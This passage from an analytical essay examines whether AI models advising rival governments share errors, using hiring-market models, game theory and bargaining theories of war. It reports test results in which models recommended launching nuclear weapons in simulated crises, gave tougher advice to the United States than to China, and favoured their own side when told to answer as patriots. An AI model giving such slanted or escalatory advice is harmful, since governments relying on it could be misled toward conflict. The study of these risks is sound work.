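| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 97% | 100% | 93% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 100% | 100% | 97% | 100% |
| Qwen3-Max | 100% | 97% | 100% | 97% |
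| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100% | 87% | 100% | 97% |

Nationality was again a poor guide to agreement. The two Chinese models gave almost the same advice as GPT-5.2 and the French model Mistral, while the American models ranged from never launching to always launching. The prompt described an academic game in which the adviser's leaders expected to win, and it did not mention civilians. Launching was therefore the winning move, and the high launch rates do not show that these models would recommend a real nuclear strike.

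Language mattered only for models that sometimes did not launch in English. In a further test with Claude Sonnet, the prompt stayed in English but told the model which language to reason in. The model launched in 93 per cent of runs when reasoning in English and 37 per cent when reasoning in Japanese. When it reasoned in Japanese, it often mentioned moral consequences and the loss of millions of lives, neither of which was in the prompt.

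Rival governments that work in different languages could therefore get different advice from the same model. But this study did not include Chinese, and Japanese has unusual associations with nuclear weapons.

### Testing for shared errors

Jensen and colleagues state that their benchmark has no ground truth. If two models both recommend that a government send an aircraft carrier to a disputed strait, whether this is good advice depends partly on what the government wants. If the government sends the carrier, nobody will learn what would have happened otherwise. Counting how often the models agree therefore cannot show whether they share a mistake or both give sensible advice.

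Models' estimates about other states are easier to check than their policy recommendations, because whether a rival was about to attack is a fact, even if it stays secret for decades. A test of shared error should therefore start with the estimates.

Researchers can draw test questions from recent events. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* asked models in March 2026 whether NATO would formally enter the war with Iran, after two missiles had flown towards British bases on Cyprus. The models reasoned more consistently about NATO's formal rules than about domestic politics. A larger test could put several hundred questions about military and diplomatic moves, all settled after the models' training data end, to American and Chinese models in English and Chinese. Researchers would then compare the models' errors.

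Researchers would have to ask each question several times, because rerunning a crisis prompt can change a model's decision, according to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026). Human forecasters should answer the same questions, to show how much of the models' correlation is unusual. The most useful result would be the average error on questions where "yes" means a hostile act, because if the models all overestimated the chance of one, both governments would get false alarms.

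Declassified archives could supply the second part of the test. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) compares eight models' choices in a simulated Greenland crisis with leaders' behaviour in territorial disputes between 1945 and 2015. But leaders make mistakes too, so their behaviour can't establish which choices were correct. Researchers could instead give one model the reports that one government had during a past crisis, give another model the rival government's reports, and ask each whether the other side intended to attack. This would measure mirrored error directly, because the archives now show what each government was planning.

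The cases would have to include real attacks, such as Egypt and Syria's attack on Israel in October 1973, because otherwise a model that always predicted peace would get a perfect score. They would also need to include false alarms, such as NATO's Able Archer exercise in November 1983, which some Soviet officials appear to have feared was cover for an attack.

Famous crises appear in models' training data, so researchers would need to disguise names and places and discard any case that a model recognised. That might leave too few cases for a precise estimate. Even with 100, a measured correlation of 0.4 could reflect a true value from about 0.2 to 0.55. Most of the statistical evidence would therefore have to come from the forecasts, while the archives would show what the errors looked like from both sides.

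Outside researchers could run these tests on public models, but only governments can test the versions on their classified networks. CSIS's *The AI Escalation Danger Trump and Xi Must Address* urges the American and Chinese leaders to discuss common benchmarks for crisis management. If both governments used the same disguised cases, they could compare which ones their models got wrong without revealing the models. Each would still have to trust the other to report its failures honestly.

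## When shared errors help two rivals and when they harm them

When two governments' advisers are wrong together, the effect on the risk of war depends on what each government does with the bad advice and how their reactions combine. Even an exact measure of how often these shared errors occur would not be enough to determine whether they make war more or less likely. The best-developed theory of shared advisers is about hiring, and only part of it applies to states.

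### Two firms and one ranking

Kleinberg and Raghavan modelled two firms that each want to hire one person from the same pool. Every candidate has a true value that is the same for both firms, but neither firm can observe it. A firm can rank the candidates with its own evaluator or with an algorithm. The algorithm is more accurate, but it gives both firms the same ranking, whereas their own evaluators make independent mistakes. The firms then hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked person still available.

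The table shows a firm's expected gain if the three candidates are worth $200,000, $100,000 and nothing. This illustrative calculation uses the Mallows model, one of the ranking models in the paper. In this model, each pair of candidates in the wrong order multiplies a ranking's likelihood by a fixed factor, here 0.5 for a firm's own evaluator and 0.46 for the algorithm. The evaluator therefore puts the best candidate first 57 per cent of the time, and the algorithm 60 per cent.

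| | Rival uses its own evaluator | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own evaluator | $124,150 | $122,880 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | $127,660 | $123,580 |

The algorithm is the better choice whatever the rival does. But if both firms choose it, each can expect $123,580, about $570 less than if both had kept their own evaluators. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under two conditions that the Mallows model always meets, for any level of human accuracy there is some more accurate algorithm that both firms will adopt even though it leaves them jointly worse off.

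The loss comes from the second hire. If both firms use the algorithm, the firm that hires second has to take the algorithm's second choice. If it used its own evaluator, it would get a fresh opinion of the remaining candidates. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to a committee filling two posts. The committee can hire the top two people from one meeting, or hire one and meet again the next day to rank the rest afresh. Under the first of their conditions, meeting again produces a better second hire on average.

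The effect is usually small. In one of the paper's examples the loss is about 4 per cent, and in another each firm gets 0.551 instead of 0.552. The effect also depends on how the rankings go wrong. Under one standard model of ranking errors, sharing an algorithm makes no difference. Under another, with 15 candidates, the second firm does slightly better when it uses the same ranking as its competitor.

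Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) proved in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* that when firms choose their advisers selfishly, the total value of the people they hire is at least half of the best achievable total, however many firms and advisers there are. (Jon Kleinberg co-wrote the 2021 paper.)

### Applicants, and competitors who gain by differing

A shared adviser can benefit the people it evaluates. Peng and Garg (2023), in *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, modelled many firms and more applicants than jobs. If all the firms use the same evaluation, an applicant who scores well gets an offer from every firm and can take the best one. If the firms evaluate separately, the same applicant might get an offer only from their third choice. Applicants as a group therefore get jobs they like better under a shared evaluation, although some good applicants get no job because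 their score is too low. The firms do worse, because with many separate evaluations they would hire almost only the best applicants, provided that extreme errors are rare.

Among states, the nearest equivalent is competition for allies. If two great powers' advisers both overrate a small state as a partner, both powers will court it and it can choose the better offer, while a state that both advisers underrate will get no offers. This is only an analogy, but it shows that an error shared by two rivals can benefit a third party.

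Competitors may also have a reason to avoid each other's adviser. In *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI*, Raghavan (2024) gives the example of the word game Scattergories, in which an answer scores only if no other player gives it. A player who sees an opponent secretly using ChatGPT would do well to pick a different chatbot. In a simple version of his model, two producers choose between a product worth 3 and a product worth 2, and they split the value if they choose the same one. Without competition, each would always make the better product. When they compete, each makes it 80 per cent of the time, but their combined earnings would be highest if each made it 60 per cent of the time. Competition therefore makes their choices more varied, but less varied than would be best for them jointly.

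In some military problems, a state does worse if it makes the same choice as its rival. A navy hiding a submarine, for example, does not want an adviser that would choose the same patrol area as the enemy's search planners. But a government that wants to know whether its rival will attack needs the right answer, even if the rival's adviser would give the same one. Raghavan limits the model to cases where similarity is harmful and notes that it does not cover cases where competitors gain by acting alike.

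### From firms to governments

States have the same private incentive as employers in the hiring model. A defence ministry will normally want the most accurate adviser available, and it has little reason to accept a worse one just to make its mistakes less like its rival's. It may not know which foundation model the rival uses.

The assumption that separate advisers make independent mistakes does not carry over so well to rival governments. Hedden and Raghavan point out that it is implausible even in hiring, because human evaluators share biases and have overlapping information. Using different language models doesn't make the errors independent either. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which 20 firms each used a randomly chosen model and interviewed their top quarter of applicants. About 20 per cent of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with less than 1 per cent if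 the firms had ranked people at random. Some of those applicants were no doubt weak, so not all of this agreement is error. Even so, two governments can probably reduce the correlation between their errors but not eliminate it.

Hedden and Raghavan also argue that markets limit the harm, because a firm can profit by hiring good candidates whom the shared algorithm overlooked. Governments have a similar but weaker incentive. If a government discovers that both sides' advisers are wrongly predicting an attack, it has learned something valuable, but it may still have to convince a frightened rival.

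The source of the harm is different too. In the hiring model, firms lose because two of them cannot hire the same person. Two governments can hold the same false belief without taking anything from each other, but they may harm each other by acting on it, at worst by going to war.

The guarantee that Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos proved gives states no assurance. It requires every candidate to be worth zero or more, but a war can leave both sides far worse off. It also requires the advice to rank any two candidates correctly at least as often as it reverses them. Kleinberg and colleagues show that the possible loss is unbounded if advisers can violate this condition without limit. An adviser that usually mistakes precautions for preparations to attack would violate the equivalent condition in the cases that matter most.

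### How often both governments are wrong

A simpler calculation shows what correlation does to a pair of governments. Suppose that each adviser is wrong with probability e and that the correlation between their errors is r. Gorbett and colleagues' formula for the chance that both are wrong then simplifies to

both err = e² + r × e(1 − e)

The first term is the chance that both would be wrong if their errors were unrelated, and the second is the increase due to correlation. Each adviser's total error rate stays at e, so the chance that at least one is wrong is 2e minus the chance that both are. If each adviser is wrong 10 per cent of the time, the results are:

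| Correlation | Both err | Exactly one errs | At least one errs | Neither errs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.190 | 0.810 |
| 0.4 | 0.046 | 0.108 | 0.154 | 0.846 |
| 0.77 | 0.079 | 0.041 | 0.121 | 0.879 |
| 1 | 0.100 | 0 | 0.100 | 0.900 |

Raising the correlation between the two governments' errors from 0 to 0.77 makes it almost eight times as likely that both are wrong, but cuts the chance that at least one is wrong by more than a third. Correlation therefore helps when one government's mistake is enough to cause a disaster, and does harm when a disaster requires mistakes by both.

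The 0.77 is Spiro's average and is only illustrative. Most recent tests gave results closer to 0.4. No study has measured the correlation for advice in a real crisis.

Most crises probably fall between the two extremes, with some danger if one government is wrong and more if both are. Let s be the chance of disaster when exactly one government is wrong, d the chance when both are, and b the chance that both are wrong. Then

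chance of disaster = 2(e − b)s + bd = 2es + b(d − 2s)

Correlation changes only b. It therefore increases the risk if d is more than twice s, and reduces the risk if d is less than twice s. This is because every additional crisis in which both governments are wrong replaces two in which only one would have been. (If one government's mistakes are more dangerous than the other's, d should be compared with the sum of their separate risks.)

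For example, suppose one mistaken government leads to war 20 per cent of the time and two lead to war 60 per cent of the time. Raising the correlation from 0 to 0.77 then increases the overall chance of war from 4.2 to 5.6 per cent. If two mistaken governments led to war only 30 per cent of the time, the same change would reduce it from 3.9 to 3.2 per cent.

The calculation also gives the nearest equivalent to Kleinberg and Raghavan's trap. Suppose state A's adviser is wrong 10 per cent of the time, and state B can choose between an equally accurate adviser from the same model family and an unrelated one that is wrong twice as often:

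| State B's adviser | Both err | At least one errs |
|---|---|---|
| Related, wrong 10% of the time, correlation 0.77 | 7.9% | 12.1% |
| Unrelated, wrong 20% of the time | 2.0% | 28.0% |

B will want the more accurate adviser, if only because it needs good advice on many other matters. If a disaster requires two mistakes, this choice makes one four times as likely, a much larger effect than the small losses in the hiring model. If one mistake is enough, the related adviser is better for B and safer for both sides.

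Developers might try to make errors less correlated by training several models on the same data with different random settings. *Monoculture Robust Learning* explains when this works. Another run may avoid a mistake that comes from the randomness of training, but if the data contain no example of a rare case, every run may fail on it, and only new data will reliably help.

### Same-direction and mirrored errors

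The formula counts errors but does not distinguish same-direction errors, which give both governments the same false belief, from mirrored errors, which give them contradictory false beliefs.

If both advisers err in the same direction, the error may keep the peace if it makes one side bolder and the other more cautious. For example, both might overestimate how many incoming missiles state A's defences would stop.

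Errors in the same direction are more dangerous when they concern a fact that affects both sides in the same way. If both advisers underestimate how many ships each navy would lose in a battle, both governments will be more willing to fight. Europe's general staffs shared an error of this kind before 1914, when they overestimated the power of attack.

A mirrored error can make both sides bolder. Suppose both advisers tend to underestimate how much an opponent will endure before giving way. A's adviser predicts that B will back down, and B's predicts that A will. Both governments then expect to win the confrontation, so at least one of them is wrong.

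The correlations that researchers have measured provide little evidence about mirrored errors, because they come from models answering the same questions. In a crisis, A and B ask different questions, each about the other. Even two copies of one model could make unrelated mistakes on those questions, for example if one state is much more secretive than the other. But a habit such as underestimating opponents could affect both answers even if the models' errors were only weakly correlated on ordinary tests.

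### Two advisers that recommend standing firm

Game theory can show how these mistakes turn into actions. In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. Two states that claim the same island may be in a similar position. The payoffs below come from Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, with A's payoff first:

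| | B yields | B stands firm |
|---|---|---|
| A yields | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| A stands firm | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

Each state does best when it stands firm and the other yields, and both do worst when neither yields. Suppose both governments are inclined to compromise, but an adviser that underestimates the opponent's resolve will recommend standing firm. If only one adviser makes this mistake, its government gets its best result and the other gets a smaller payoff. If both advisers make it, neither state yields and both get their worst result.

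When a collision requires both states' advisers to be wrong, correlated errors harm both states. If each adviser is wrong 10 per cent of the time, raising the correlation between their errors from 0 to 0.77 increases the chance of a collision from 1 to 7.9 per cent and lowers each state's average payoff from 5.67 to 5.46. Real models may lean towards standing firm, since none conceded in Payne's simulated nuclear crises.

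### Two advisers that predict an attack

An assurance game has a different structure. Both states would prefer peace, but each would rather strike than wait for an attack:

| | B holds back | B strikes |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 6, 6 | 0, 4 |
| A strikes | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

With these payoffs, a government should strike if it thinks the chance of an attack is above one half. Suppose neither state intends to attack, but each adviser has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly predicting that the rival state will attack. If both advisers make this mistake, both states strike. But one mistake is enough to start a war, because the mistaken government will attack a rival that was holding back.

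Correlation therefore makes war less likely, even though both governments expect an attack almost eight times as often. At a correlation of 0.77, the chance of war falls from 19 to 12.1 per cent, and each state's average payoff rises from 5.24 to 5.52. The example of two frightened navies might suggest the opposite.

But navies usually go on alert before they attack. Suppose a government that expects an attack raises its alert level and then watches the other side for a day. If the other side stays calm, the government stands down. If both sides have raised their alert levels, each takes the other's alert as confirmation, and they fight. Both governments must now be mistaken for war to start, and the same increase in correlation raises the chance of that from 1 to 7.9 per cent.

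The danger of shared false alarms may therefore depend on how much time a calm government has to reassure a frightened one. If a government's first reaction is to launch missiles, a single false alarm is a catastrophe, and it is better for the two sides' false alarms to coincide. If its first reaction is an alert it can reverse, a rival whose adviser has not made the same mistake is a valuable safeguard. The calculation leaves out much of what happens in a real crisis, including the chance that the other side's alert will frighten the calm government.

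Governments might also reason about each other's advisers. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) shows that firms that share an algorithm can do far better by using its output strategically than by following it. A government that suspects its rival has a similar adviser could infer that the rival's preparations come from fear, and respond with reassurance. But the same inference could alarm the government further, since a rival that wrongly expects an attack may be about to strike first.

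### An adviser that gives different instructions

A common adviser can sometimes do better than two separate ones. Aumann introduced correlated equilibrium in 1974. A chance device picks a combination of actions with known probabilities, and each player privately learns only the action assigned to it. The arrangement is an equilibrium if no player can gain by choosing a different action while the others follow their assignments.

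In Chicken, the device could choose with equal probability among three combinations: both yield, only A stands firm, or only B stands firm. A player instructed to stand firm knows that the other is instructed to yield, so obeying earns 7 and disobeying earns 6. A player instructed to yield knows that the other is equally likely to yield or stand firm, so obeying earns 4 on average and disobeying earns 3.5. Both players therefore obey, they never collide, and each earns 5 on average.

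Without the device, the two players act independently, and in the best equilibrium that treats them alike, each stands firm a third of the time. They then collide one time in nine and earn about 4.67 each on average. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) shows that a device can achieve the highest total of any correlated equilibrium of this game by telling both players to yield half the time, only the first to stand firm a quarter of the time, and only the second to stand firm the remaining quarter. Each player then earns 5.25 on average.

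The device works because it never tells both sides to stand firm. Two governments that consult the same language model separately don't get this benefit, because neither copy has access to the other's recommendation. They may also lose the privacy that the device needs, because a government could ask its own copy what it would advise the rival to do. If a government that was told to yield learned that its rival had been told the same, it would do better to stand firm.

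Aumann also proved that rational players whose beliefs differ only because they have different information will always act in line with some correlated equilibrium. In this game of Chicken, both sides would then stand firm at most one time in five. Mirrored error violates the assumption about beliefs, because the two governments disagree due to biased advice rather than different information. Even if both reasoned perfectly from their advice, they could both stand firm every time.

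Experiments also suggest that language models are poor at choosing differently from one another. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, asked 16 models, all from 2025 or earlier, to name things such as a city or a colour. Some prompts offered a reward for matching another player's answer, and others for giving a different one. The table shows how often two players gave the same answer:

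| Players | No reward for matching or differing | Reward for matching | Reward for differing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different models | 36% | 52% | 8% |

The models often reasoned correctly that they should pick something obscure, but two copies would then pick the same obscure answer. Telling a model it faced an identical copy reduced matches by only about 2 percentage points. When Ballestero and colleagues asked the models to list up to 100 answers and then choose one at random, copies matched 12 per cent of the time and different models 3 per cent, so the models could have done better. Naming a city is far removed from a military crisis, but in Chicken, too, the players need to avoid both standing firm.

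Real states have an advantage over the players in this experiment because their positions differ. If one state already holds the disputed island, both advisers could follow the rule that the holder stands firm and the challenger yields. The advisers would then give different instructions without communicating, and each government would do best to follow its instructions as long as it expected the other to do the same.

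A bias could accidentally have the same effect. In the tests by Jensen and colleagues, models generally recommended tougher action to the United States than to China. If both governments followed such advice in a game of Chicken, they would avoid a collision, but China would always get the smaller payoff and so would have good reason to seek advice elsewhere.

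## Shared AI estimates of who would win a war

In Chicken and the assurance game, each government has only two choices. Real governments can usually negotiate as well, and the terms they will accept depend partly on how well they expect to do in a war. If both use related AI models to estimate this, their estimates may be wrong but similar. One well-known theory of war implies that the similarity would make a settlement easier to reach.

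There is no public evidence that any government relies on AI to estimate who would win a war. In *Code, Command, and Conflict*, Mishra, Pandey and colleagues (2025) wrote that systems able to predict the outcomes of military engagements very precisely were still hypothetical, although prototypes could already be used in war games. The argument about shared estimates therefore rests on formal models and past wars.

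### When a deal is possible

The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued that most wars start because two countries disagree about which is stronger. If each expects to win, neither will accept the terms the other is willing to offer. The economist Donald Wittman applied the same idea to how wars end, arguing that the two sides fight until their estimates are close enough for a settlement. Political scientists call this the mutual-optimism explanation of war. Two sides are mutually optimistic when their estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than 100 per cent, for example 70 per cent and 60 per cent.

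Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, showed when disagreement about who would win rules out a deal. In one example, two states dispute $100. They can agree on a split, or each can pay $20 to fight for the whole sum. If both think the odds are even, each expects to gain $30 from war ($50 in expected winnings minus the $20 cost), so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30. Such splits exist because fighting would cost the two states $40 in total. But if each is certain of winning, each expects to gain $80 from war, and no split of $100 can give both that much.

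The general condition takes only a few steps. Let the disputed prize be worth 1. Let pA be A's estimate of A's chance of winning, pB be B's estimate of that same chance, and cA and cB be the two sides' costs of war as shares of the prize. A expects to get pA − cA from a war, so it will not accept a smaller share than that. B expects to get 1 − pB − cB, so it will let A have at most pB + cB. A deal is possible if A's minimum is no higher than B's maximum, or

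pA − pB ≤ cA + cB

The left-hand side is the gap between the two estimates. Because B puts its own chance at 1 − pB, the gap is also the amount by which the sum of the two sides' estimates of their own chances exceeds one. Mutual optimism rules out a deal only if this gap is larger than the combined costs of war.

The condition assumes that the states can divide the prize and that they judge a gamble by its average result. It does not include A's true chance of winning, so two governments can settle on the basis of a shared mistake. Suppose A and B are evenly matched and each would lose the equivalent of 0.1 of the prize by fighting, but both governments' models estimate A's chance of winning at 80 per cent. A will insist on at least 0.7 of the prize, and B will concede up to 0.9. They can reach a deal and avoid war, but B loses territory because of the error, since with correct estimates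 it would have conceded no more than 0.6.

### How correlation changes the gap

To see how much correlated estimates might help, suppose that each adviser's error about A's chance follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.15. About two thirds of its estimates will then be within 15 percentage points of the truth. Suppose also that the costs of war add up to 0.2. The gap between the estimates is one error minus the other, so any error that the advisers share cancels out. If the correlation between their errors is r, then

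standard deviation of the gap = 0.15 × √(2(1 − r))

If the two states' errors are unrelated, the gap between their estimates has a standard deviation of 0.21 and is too large for a deal about 17 per cent of the time. At Spiro's average correlation of 0.77, the standard deviation is 0.10, and the gap is too large only about 2.5 per cent of the time.

But an adviser might also favour the government that uses it, as models did in *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* when told to answer as patriots. A defence ministry's model might overrate the ministry's own forces, perhaps because the documents it receives come from officers who want to look good. Suppose each adviser overstates its own side's chance of winning by 0.08. This raises A's estimate of A's chance by 0.08 and lowers B's estimate of it by the same amount, so the two estimates differ by 0.16 on average. A further difference of 0.04 is enough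 to rule out a deal. At a correlation of 0.77, this happens about 35 per cent of the time.

The table shows how often no deal is possible for three sizes of this own-side bias:

| Correlation between errors | No bias | Each favours its own side by 0.08 | Each favours its own side by 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17% | 43% | 57% |
| 0.4 | 11% | 40% | 60% |
| 0.77 | 2.5% | 35% | 65% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

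With a bias of 0.08, correlation still helps, though much less than before at the levels researchers have measured. With a bias of 0.12, it makes a deal less likely. The two biases then add up to 0.24, more than the costs of war, so a deal is possible only if the advisers' other errors happen to bring the estimates closer together. This happens less often as those errors become more correlated.

Own-side bias would lead models advising rival states to err in opposite directions, each overestimating its own side's chances, so ordinary tests of error correlation would miss it. A better test would be to have each model estimate the odds of the same war twice, once as an adviser to each side.

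The percentages in the table are not probabilities of war. In *War Is in the Error Term*, Gartzke (1999) argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that chance partly determines whether a particular crisis ends in war.

### A shared overestimate of the gain from striking first

If both sides overrate the advantage of attacking first, their agreement does not help them. Fearon compares such states to two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than risk a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise not to. This is worse than the assurance game, in which a government wants to strike only if it expects to be attacked.

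Let pf be A's chance of winning if A attacks first, and ps its chance if B does. A will keep the peace only if it gets at least pf − cA, and B will do so only if A gets no more than ps + cB. No peaceful split will last if

pf − ps > cA + cB

The left-hand side is the gain from striking first. Suppose the two states are evenly matched, war costs each of them 0.1, and A's true chance of winning is 55 per cent if it attacks and 45 per cent if B does. The gain is then 0.1, and any split that gives A between 0.45 and 0.55 is stable. Suppose instead that both governments' models estimate these chances at 65 and 35 per cent. A will attack unless it gets at least 0.55, and B will attack unless A gets 0.45 or less. No split satisfies both conditions, so the two governments cannot trust each other to keep to one, even though they agree on every number.

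Here correlation between the advisers' errors makes peace less likely. A and B each decide whether to attack using their own estimate of the gain. If the states are evenly matched, peace fails when the average of the two estimates exceeds the total costs of war. If the advisers' errors are unrelated, one side's underestimate may offset the other's overestimate. For example, if the true gain is 0.1, the costs total 0.2 and each adviser's error has a standard deviation of 0.1, peace fails about 8 per cent of the time with unrelated errors and about 14 per cent with a correlation of 0.77.

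If two rival states make the same error about who would win a war, the errors cancel out, because whether the states can reach a deal depends on the difference between their estimates. Shared errors about the advantage of striking first add up, as do shared underestimates of the costs of war, which lead one state to demand more and the other to concede less.

Fearon doubts that a first-strike advantage often causes a war by itself. European leaders apparently held extreme views about the benefits of attacking first in July 1914, but they had already lived at peace with the same military technology. He thinks it more plausible that such beliefs make other causes of war more dangerous by leaving less room for a deal. In the example, raising both estimates of the gain from 0.1 to 0.15 would leave a deal possible but halve the range of stable splits.

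### Whether mutual optimism causes wars at all

Bringing two governments' estimates closer together may not prevent wars if mutual optimism does not cause them. In *Mutual Optimism and War*, Fey and Ramsay (2007) argue that mutual optimism cannot make rational governments fight when war requires both to choose it, because each should learn from the other's willingness to fight.

They illustrate this with a dice game. Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own number. If both agree to play, the higher number wins, but each player pays a small fee. At first, Alice might decide to play if she rolls a 4 or more. But Bob will reason the same way, so if he agrees to play he must have at least a 4, and the best Alice can do with a 4 is tie. She should therefore wait for a 5. Bob will also wait for a 5, so a 5 is no longer good enough. Eventually each will play only with a 6, which guarantees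 a tie and the loss of the fee, so neither should ever play.

The same logic applies if the private numbers are secret reports about each side's army. A government that finds its rival willing to fight should conclude that it has overrated itself or underrated the rival. Fey and Ramsay prove that such reports cannot lead to war in equilibrium if either side can always choose a settlement, the terms do not depend on how the two sides behave in the crisis, and both sides had the same beliefs before they received the reports. If the two governments could still communicate on the eve of a war, one of them would always want to make an offer that the other would accept.

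The result holds under some kinds of faulty reasoning, such as ignoring bad news. But Fey and Ramsay acknowledge that war may be possible if the two sides' initial beliefs differ for reasons other than information. Two AI advisers, each biased in favour of its own user, could create such a difference. If neither government knew about the bias, each would mistake its adviser's optimistic estimate for knowledge, and the reasoning that stops Alice and Bob from playing might not prevent a war.

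Slantchev and Tarar, in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, object that no state can impose peace on an opponent that prefers to fight. In their example, which fits Fey and Ramsay's assumptions, war is worth a quarter of the prize to each of two evenly matched states, and the available settlement gives the first state four fifths and the second one fifth. The second state would rather fight, but the first can keep the peace by choosing to negotiate. According to Slantchev and Tarar, the assumption that one state can keep the peace alone prevents war in the model and has nothing to do with optimism.

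They also reject the comparison with a bet, because a state's apparent willingness to fight is less informative than a player's willingness to bet. A weak government often has a reason to pretend that it is ready to fight, since its rival might make concessions. Alice has no reason to pretend that she wants to play with a low number, because Bob might accept.

In the model that Slantchev and Tarar prefer, one state makes a final offer to a rival that may be strong or weak. Suppose the rival would win 70 per cent of the time if strong and 40 per cent if weak, and each side loses 0.1 of the prize's value by fighting. A strong rival will then accept no less than 0.6 of the prize, and a weak one no less than 0.3. An offer of 0.6 guarantees peace but gives a weak rival more than necessary, while an offer of 0.3 leads to war if the rival is strong. The first state does better on average with the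 low offer if the chance that the rival is strong is below 60 per cent. War happens when the first state is confident enough to make the low offer and the rival really is strong, which Slantchev and Tarar count as mutual optimism.

An AI adviser that underrated the rival would make the low offer more tempting. If the rival's own adviser made the same mistake, the rival might believe that it was weak and accept 0.3; otherwise, it would fight. In this model, too, a shared error about who would win can keep the peace.

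Fey and Ramsay (2011), in *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight*, reply that only one side in Slantchev and Tarar's model has private information, so the optimism in it is not really mutual. If the other side has even a little private information, war and mutual optimism no longer always occur together. They also drop their own assumption that both sides have to choose war. If either side can start one, the possibility that just one state is optimistic creates some risk of war. They compare this to an office that two students share. The light is on when both are there, but this doesn't show that it takes two people to turn it on, because the light is also on in offices with only one student.

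Fey and Ramsay (2019), in *Reasoning about War with Uncertainty about Victory*, give an example of how weak the link between optimism and war can be. Each of two states secretly has a new weapon, a defence against it, or neither. A state with the weapon beats an unprotected state 90 per cent of the time but a defended one only 30 per cent of the time, and all other wars are even. In peace, each state gets half the prize, and the losses from fighting are small. A state that has the weapon or the defence, and knows only what it has itself, puts its chance of winning at about 57 per cent, so it is optimistic.

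Only states with the weapon attack. A defended state's choice matters only if its rival isn't already attacking, which means the rival doesn't have the weapon. The odds are then even, and war is not worth fighting. Two defended states therefore stay at peace even though both are optimistic, while a state with the weapon attacks an undefended one that expects to lose. In another example, war can break out even when both sides are pessimistic.

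Neither side of this debate wrote about AI advisers, but the debate suggests a limit on the benefit of shared estimates. If one government's optimism is enough to start a war, a shared estimate helps only when the other government can make concessions. In the earlier example, the states are evenly matched, but both states' models give A an 80 per cent chance of winning. If B can offer more territory, the two can settle. But if B's voters won't allow any change to an equal split, A expects to gain by attacking, because war seems to be worth 0.7 and peace only 0.5. B's agreement with A's estimate doesn't prevent the attack, and A's actual chance of winning is only 50 per cent.

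### Why one model can give two estimates

Governments that use the same model may still disagree about who would win. Fearon gives three reasons why any two governments might disagree. Leaders may judge emotionally, for example by believing nationalist claims about their soldiers' courage. Analysts may reach different conclusions from the same facts because war is so complex. Or one government may know something the other doesn't. Using the same model could reduce the second kind of disagreement, because both governments would interpret the facts in much the same way. But it can't remove the third, because neither army will give its war plans to its rival's copy of the model.

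Fearon's examples include the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win, and most European observers agreed. Japan's chief of staff put Japan's chance at 50 per cent if it attacked at once. The two sides' estimates of their own chances added up to nearly 150 per cent. Much of the disagreement came from information that only Japan had. Its intelligence service had a clear picture of Russian forces in the region, and its leaders knew how much their relatively untested army had improved.

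If both governments had been able to consult a language model trained on the public writing of the time, it would presumably have given both of them the European view. But Japanese officers could have added their secret reports to the question and received a very different answer. Japan couldn't have corrected Russia's estimate by sharing what it knew. The Russians had no reason to believe Japanese claims about the quality of Japan's army, and revealing the plan of attack could have ruined it.

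Governments may even create uncertainty deliberately. Meirowitz and Sartori (2008), in *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War*, model two states that start with no secrets and choose how much to spend on their armed forces before they bargain. Each has a reason to keep the other uncertain about its strength, even though this creates a risk of war. Meirowitz and Sartori think this helps explain why states spend so much on secrecy and so often disagree about the balance of power.

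*AI Prediction Services and Risks of War*, a forum post based on a ten-week student research project, argues that better AI prediction might lead states to work harder at being unpredictable. It also suggests that military strength is hard to predict but easy to misrepresent, and that governments might run separate national prediction services that disagree.

There is some evidence that better information reduces conflict. The post cites a 2021 study by Early and Gartzke, which found that states with reconnaissance satellites were significantly less likely to be involved in military disputes with many deaths. *Learning When to Fight* (Gibilisco, Hirsch and Minowa, 2026) describes a 2025 study by Tchaouchev of the spread of cannon in the fifteenth century, which found that early uncertainty about how well cannon worked fuelled conflict, but later demonstrations in battle reduced it by bringing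 states' beliefs closer together. An AI adviser's estimate is a poor substitute for such a public demonstration, because rival states cannot see the estimates that each other's generals receive.

AI might also help a government assess its own forces, for example by finding weaknesses in thousands of maintenance records. If AI made such assessments cheaper, war could become more or less likely, depending on how much they cost before. Gibilisco and colleagues model a state that can pay to learn its own strength in secret before its rival makes an offer. If learning costs too much, neither side knows more than the other and they settle. If it is cheap, the state always learns its strength and sometimes finds it is strong enough to reject the offer. War is most likely when the cost is moderate, because the rival cannot tell whether the state has learned its strength and may make an offer that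 the state rejects.

Even if AI made two governments' estimates more alike, it might change the conditions for peace in other ways. Lindsay (2024), in *The More Dismal Science*, divides the bargaining model into four parts: each side's power to win, the costs of war, each side's demands, and uncertainty about the other three. AI can affect all four. It can reduce the cost of war by replacing soldiers with machines, which narrows the range of deals that both sides would prefer to war, or increase the cost by making it easier to destroy the enemy's forces. It can make an army stronger, but if this strength depends on surprise, the army cannot reveal it to deter an attack. It can also give states more to fight over, for example by making Taiwan's chip factories more important to the United States. Lindsay concludes that the overall effect of AI is indeterminate.

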